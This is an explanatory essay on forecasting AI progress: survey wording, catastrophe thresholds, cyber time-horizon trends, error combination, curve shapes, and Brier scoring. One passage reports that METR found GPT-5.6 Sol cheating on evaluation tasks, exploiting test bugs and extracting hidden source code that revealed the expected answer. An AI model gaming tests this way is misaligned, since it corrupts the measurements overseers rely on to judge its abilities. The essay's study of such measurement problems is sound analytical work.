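The wording of a question can change what its answer means. In an early LEAP wave, panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. The average expert's figure for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first presented as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But a panellist could answer 23% while being certain that only a minority would choose rapid progress, and so see no chance of it being the majority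 view. After criticism, the Institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

Estimates of the chance of "catastrophe" also vary with the threshold. Alsumaria's *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, describes a survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The researchers gave a 12% chance that, even with efforts to reduce the risk, AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, defined as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people.

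LEAP's experts gave much higher probabilities when the question required less harm. Their median estimate was a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 16% by 2031. The same panel's estimate can therefore be 0.3% or about 16%, depending mainly on how much harm the question requires.

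The rules for resolving a forecast can cause similar trouble. LEAP's experts gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released, so the forecast is still open even though a government has intervened.

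*AI 2027* has the same weakness in its biology forecast for late 2025, which described a leading model that could "offer substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons". By then, several developers had strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out such help. Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.5 clearly improved people's written plans, but Active Site had found no significant effect on its main measure in the laboratory. The forecast correctly predicted developers' concern, but whether it was right about the model depends on how much help is "substantial", and the scenario gave no test for that. The Institute's question about matching a top virology team was narrower, and a comparison with five teams was enough to answer it.

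## Stating the uncertainty and scoring the projection

A projection of cyber ability can go wrong in five ways. The measurements behind the trend are noisy, the forecaster may pick the wrong curve or period, the test may be too easy for the newest models, testers may not get a model to show everything it can do, and success on the test may not carry over to real targets. Published error bars mostly cover measurement noise, so they are usually too narrow for a forecast.

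### Growth over 24 months

AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks does not depend on any one model. When AISI refitted the trend leaving out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over 24 months, the horizon would grow 58-fold with a doubling time of 4.1 months and 28-fold with one of 5.0 months.

A forecaster could just as well have started from another published trend.

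| Trend | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI since late 2024, leaving out one model at a time | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 58 to 28 times |
| AISI since late 2024, all models before Claude Mythos Preview | 4.7 months | 34 times |
| Lyptus since 2024 | 5.7 months | 19 times |
| AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 8 times |
| Lyptus since 2019 | 9.8 months | 5 times |

Leaving out a model changes the result by at most a factor of two, while switching between the four trends changes it by a factor of six, so the choice of trend matters more than the reported error of the fit. Recent results support the faster trends, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than both of AISI's doubling times implied. But a forecaster who expects reinforcement learning to become too expensive has a reason to give the slower trends some weight.

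Leaving out one model also can't reveal an error that affects all of them. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 software tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In the same piece, one of the main developers of the time-horizon method passes on a colleague's warning that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

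### Near the top of the test

Estimates become less stable as models approach the limit of what a test can measure. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a penalty in its fitting procedure that had made every success curve slightly too shallow. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every four months, so it hardly affects a two-year projection.

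Other reasonable choices change the estimate more. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which fell to about seven when METR used only its private tasks. Using different success curves lowered the 12-hour estimate by up to 35%. Errors in the human times might account for another 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. When measurements are noisy, the tasks that appear longest are often shorter than estimated, which makes the best models look better than they are.

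Failures on easy tasks can also distort the result. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it dropped below 50% at a longer task length. Most of these alternatives still lie within METR's wide error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from under two hours to over twenty.

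METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
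| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The middle figure is very uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

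### Test conditions and real targets

Giving a model more tokens usually raises its score, so the uncertainty from elicitation extends further above an estimate than below it. A forecast that specifies a token budget applies only to that budget, and someone who uses more tokens will probably get better results.

The difference between tests and real work is harder to quantify. METR reports that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models interpret images poorly. METR's tasks are also self-contained and clearly defined, and can be graded by a program. Developers train models extensively on such tasks, so scores on them may overstate what a model can do elsewhere.

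Some real jobs also require much higher reliability than a test can measure. METR's author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, but the whole suite has only 228. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be below 1%, because if 2% were impossible, every model would have a measured 99% horizon of zero.

Estimating how often a model would get past a company's security team requires a separate forecast, with evidence from real networks. A time horizon of 40 hours on a test suite may be measured perfectly and still not show this, so widening its error bars is a poor way to allow for the difference.

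### Combining the errors

The two-year projection can start from April 2026, when Mythos Preview's 80% horizon could plausibly have been from 2 to 12 hours. Multiplying the lower figure by the slowest growth in the table gives 11 hours for April 2028, and multiplying the higher figure by the fastest growth gives about 690 hours. Both results are unlikely because each requires every error to go in the same direction.

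If the errors are independent, the forecaster can combine them by measuring each range in doublings, squaring the widths, adding them and taking the square root. The leave-one-out range is 1.1 doublings wide, the choice of trend 2.7 and the starting point 2.6:

√(1.1² + 2.7² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.9 doublings.

Counted in doublings, the midpoint of the starting range is 4.9 hours and the midpoint of the growth range is about 14 times. The central estimate is therefore 67 hours, with a range from about 18 to 250 hours. These figures assume AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens.

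Even this range is probably too narrow, because a high starting point makes a high growth rate more likely. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 12 hours, growth up to April 2026 was faster than one doubling every 4.7 months. The range also assumes that growth stays exponential.

### Why early data cannot settle the shape of the curve

Growth could slow as it approaches a ceiling, producing an S-shaped curve, or each doubling could take less time than the last. The table compares three invented horizons that start at the same length. The exponential one doubles every 4.7 months. The S-shaped one starts at nearly the same rate but levels off at 20 times its starting length. In the accelerating one, the first doubling takes 4.7 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

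| Time since start | S-shaped | Exponential | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.7 times | 5.9 times | 7.0 times |
| 24 months | 13 times | 34 times | 110 times |
| 36 months | 18 times | 200 times | 14,000 times |

After a year, the highest result is only 1.5 times the lowest. METR's error bars have typically been a factor of two in each direction, so they would hide the difference. After three years, the highest result is more than 700 times the lowest.

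The formula for the S-shaped curve shows why the early data look so similar:

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the date at which the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Well before m, the curve is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − m)). It is lower by a fraction h/K, so a horizon at a tenth of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential. The gap grows to a factor of two at m.

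Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons up to November 2025 and dated its halfway point to 6 June 2025. Their curve matched the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, but they gave it an extra parameter and fitted it to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits their logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair and present their work as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

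Later results count against that particular curve. An S-shaped curve levels off at twice the height it has at its halfway point, so this one would have needed to be at six hours or more at its halfway point in June 2025 to allow for Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released five months after the halfway point, at under five hours. But someone who expects a plateau can always fit a new curve with a later halfway point.

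Ge and colleagues also tried a model that multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for a model's base ability and one for the gain from reasoning. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough. METR's tests are poorly suited to checking this, since METR (2026) already described its expanded suite as nearly saturated in February. Epoch AI's general index was still rising at its usual pace in November, and AISI reported the first solutions of Zero Energy in December. Both are evidence against a plateau in the second half of 2026, though neither measures task length.

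The case for acceleration rests partly on how the time horizon is defined. A system that could do anything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially to reach that point. METR's author accepts this argument but notes that there is little data on the size of the effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the one parameter that controls this effect can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

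In the accelerating case above, the horizon would become infinite after 47 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that time horizons can go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing the same. It also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, for instance if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. In its more realistic models, results from a limited period can't show whether growth will eventually explode.

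Equal steps on a time-horizon chart may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A method that allowed for this predicted results on held-out tasks better than the version of METR's method they used for comparison, on all 12 of their measures.

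Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that tasks longer than today's could include another stretch where difficulty barely rises with length, or one where it rises steeply. The measured horizon could then shoot up in the first case or stall in the second, even if models kept improving at the same rate.

### Making the forecast testable

A projection can be checked only if the forecaster says in advance what would count as being right. The two-year projection could become this forecast:

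*By 30 April 2028, a developer will have released a model with an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours on AISI's cyber tasks, using at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Probability: 70%.*

The probability comes from the range above. If the forecaster treats 18 to 250 hours as an 80% interval and assumes the number of doublings is normally distributed, there is about a 70% chance that the horizon exceeds 40 hours. Treating the range as a 95% interval would imply more confidence and raise the chance to about 78%.

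The forecast also needs a rule for what to do if the test saturates. AISI's longest task in May 2026 took 12 hours, so that suite could not show whether a model had reached 40 hours. The forecaster might require at least 20 tasks longer than 40 hours, with measured human times, and name a harder test to use if AISI does not add them. Cancelling the forecast instead would be a mistake. A test is most likely to saturate when progress is fast, so cancelling would remove the cases in which the forecaster underestimated progress.

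Two smaller rules would prevent arguments later. One is to count cheating as failure, as METR normally does. The other is to set a deadline for results, such as six months after a model's release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may come long after a release and that METR may skip some models.

In biology, a forecast could predict the result of a repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial, with the same tasks and about 250 people in each group. It would give the probability that, by a stated date, the 95% interval for the effect of AI help lies entirely above no effect. The token budget matters less here because participants decide how much to use the models, but the forecast should specify which models they get and whether the safety filters are on.

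### Scoring the result

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a model reaches the 40-hour horizon in time, the forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If none does, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who said 50% would score 0.25 either way.

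Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects an average score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, compared with 0.30 from reporting 100% and 0.25 from reporting 50%.

One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because forecasts of 70% should fail three times in ten. A better measure is the average score across forecasts for several horizons, such as 8, 40 and 160 hours, at several dates and on more than one test. But these outcomes are correlated, because a single unexpectedly strong model could settle most of them at once. Twenty such forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of skill than twenty on unrelated subjects.

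Scoring works badly for very rare events. Ten years without a human-caused epidemic would favour a forecaster who had put the yearly chance at 0.3% over one who had put it at 1.5%, but by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13 to 1. For biological risk, it is more practical to score forecasts of intermediate steps, such as the results of laboratory trials, although accuracy about those steps doesn't guarantee accuracy about epidemics.

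### Signs of a slowdown or an acceleration

A single disappointing release is weak evidence of a slowdown. The difference between doubling every 4.7 months and every 8 months is about 0.09 doublings a month. If each measured horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the difference between two independent measurements is uncertain by about 1.4 doublings. The two trends would take 16 months to diverge by that much. Testing several models on the same tasks shortens the wait, because some errors are common to all of them and cancel out.

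The thresholds in this table are matters of judgement, but fixing them now makes it harder to explain away a surprise later.

| Measure | Slowdown | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber time horizon, on an unsaturated test with a fixed token budget | Doubling time above 8 months for more than a year | Doubling time below 3 months over several releases |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, recently rising by 14 points a year | Less than 7 points in a year | More than 20 points in a year |
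| Gains between model generations at equal cost | Close to zero, even if top scores still rise | Larger with each generation |
| AISI's next hardened cyber range | Unsolved a year after the first attempts | Solved by a model released before AISI finished building it |
| Odds of a correct answer on the Virology Capabilities Test, same version | Less than 1.3 times higher after a year | More than 3 times higher after a year |

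Any of these measures can mislead on its own. More refusals could flatten the virology scores, and public results could stall if a developer kept its best model for internal use. A new task suite could make the measured horizon jump even if the models haven't changed, so testers should run some older models on both suites before anyone treats the jump as progress.
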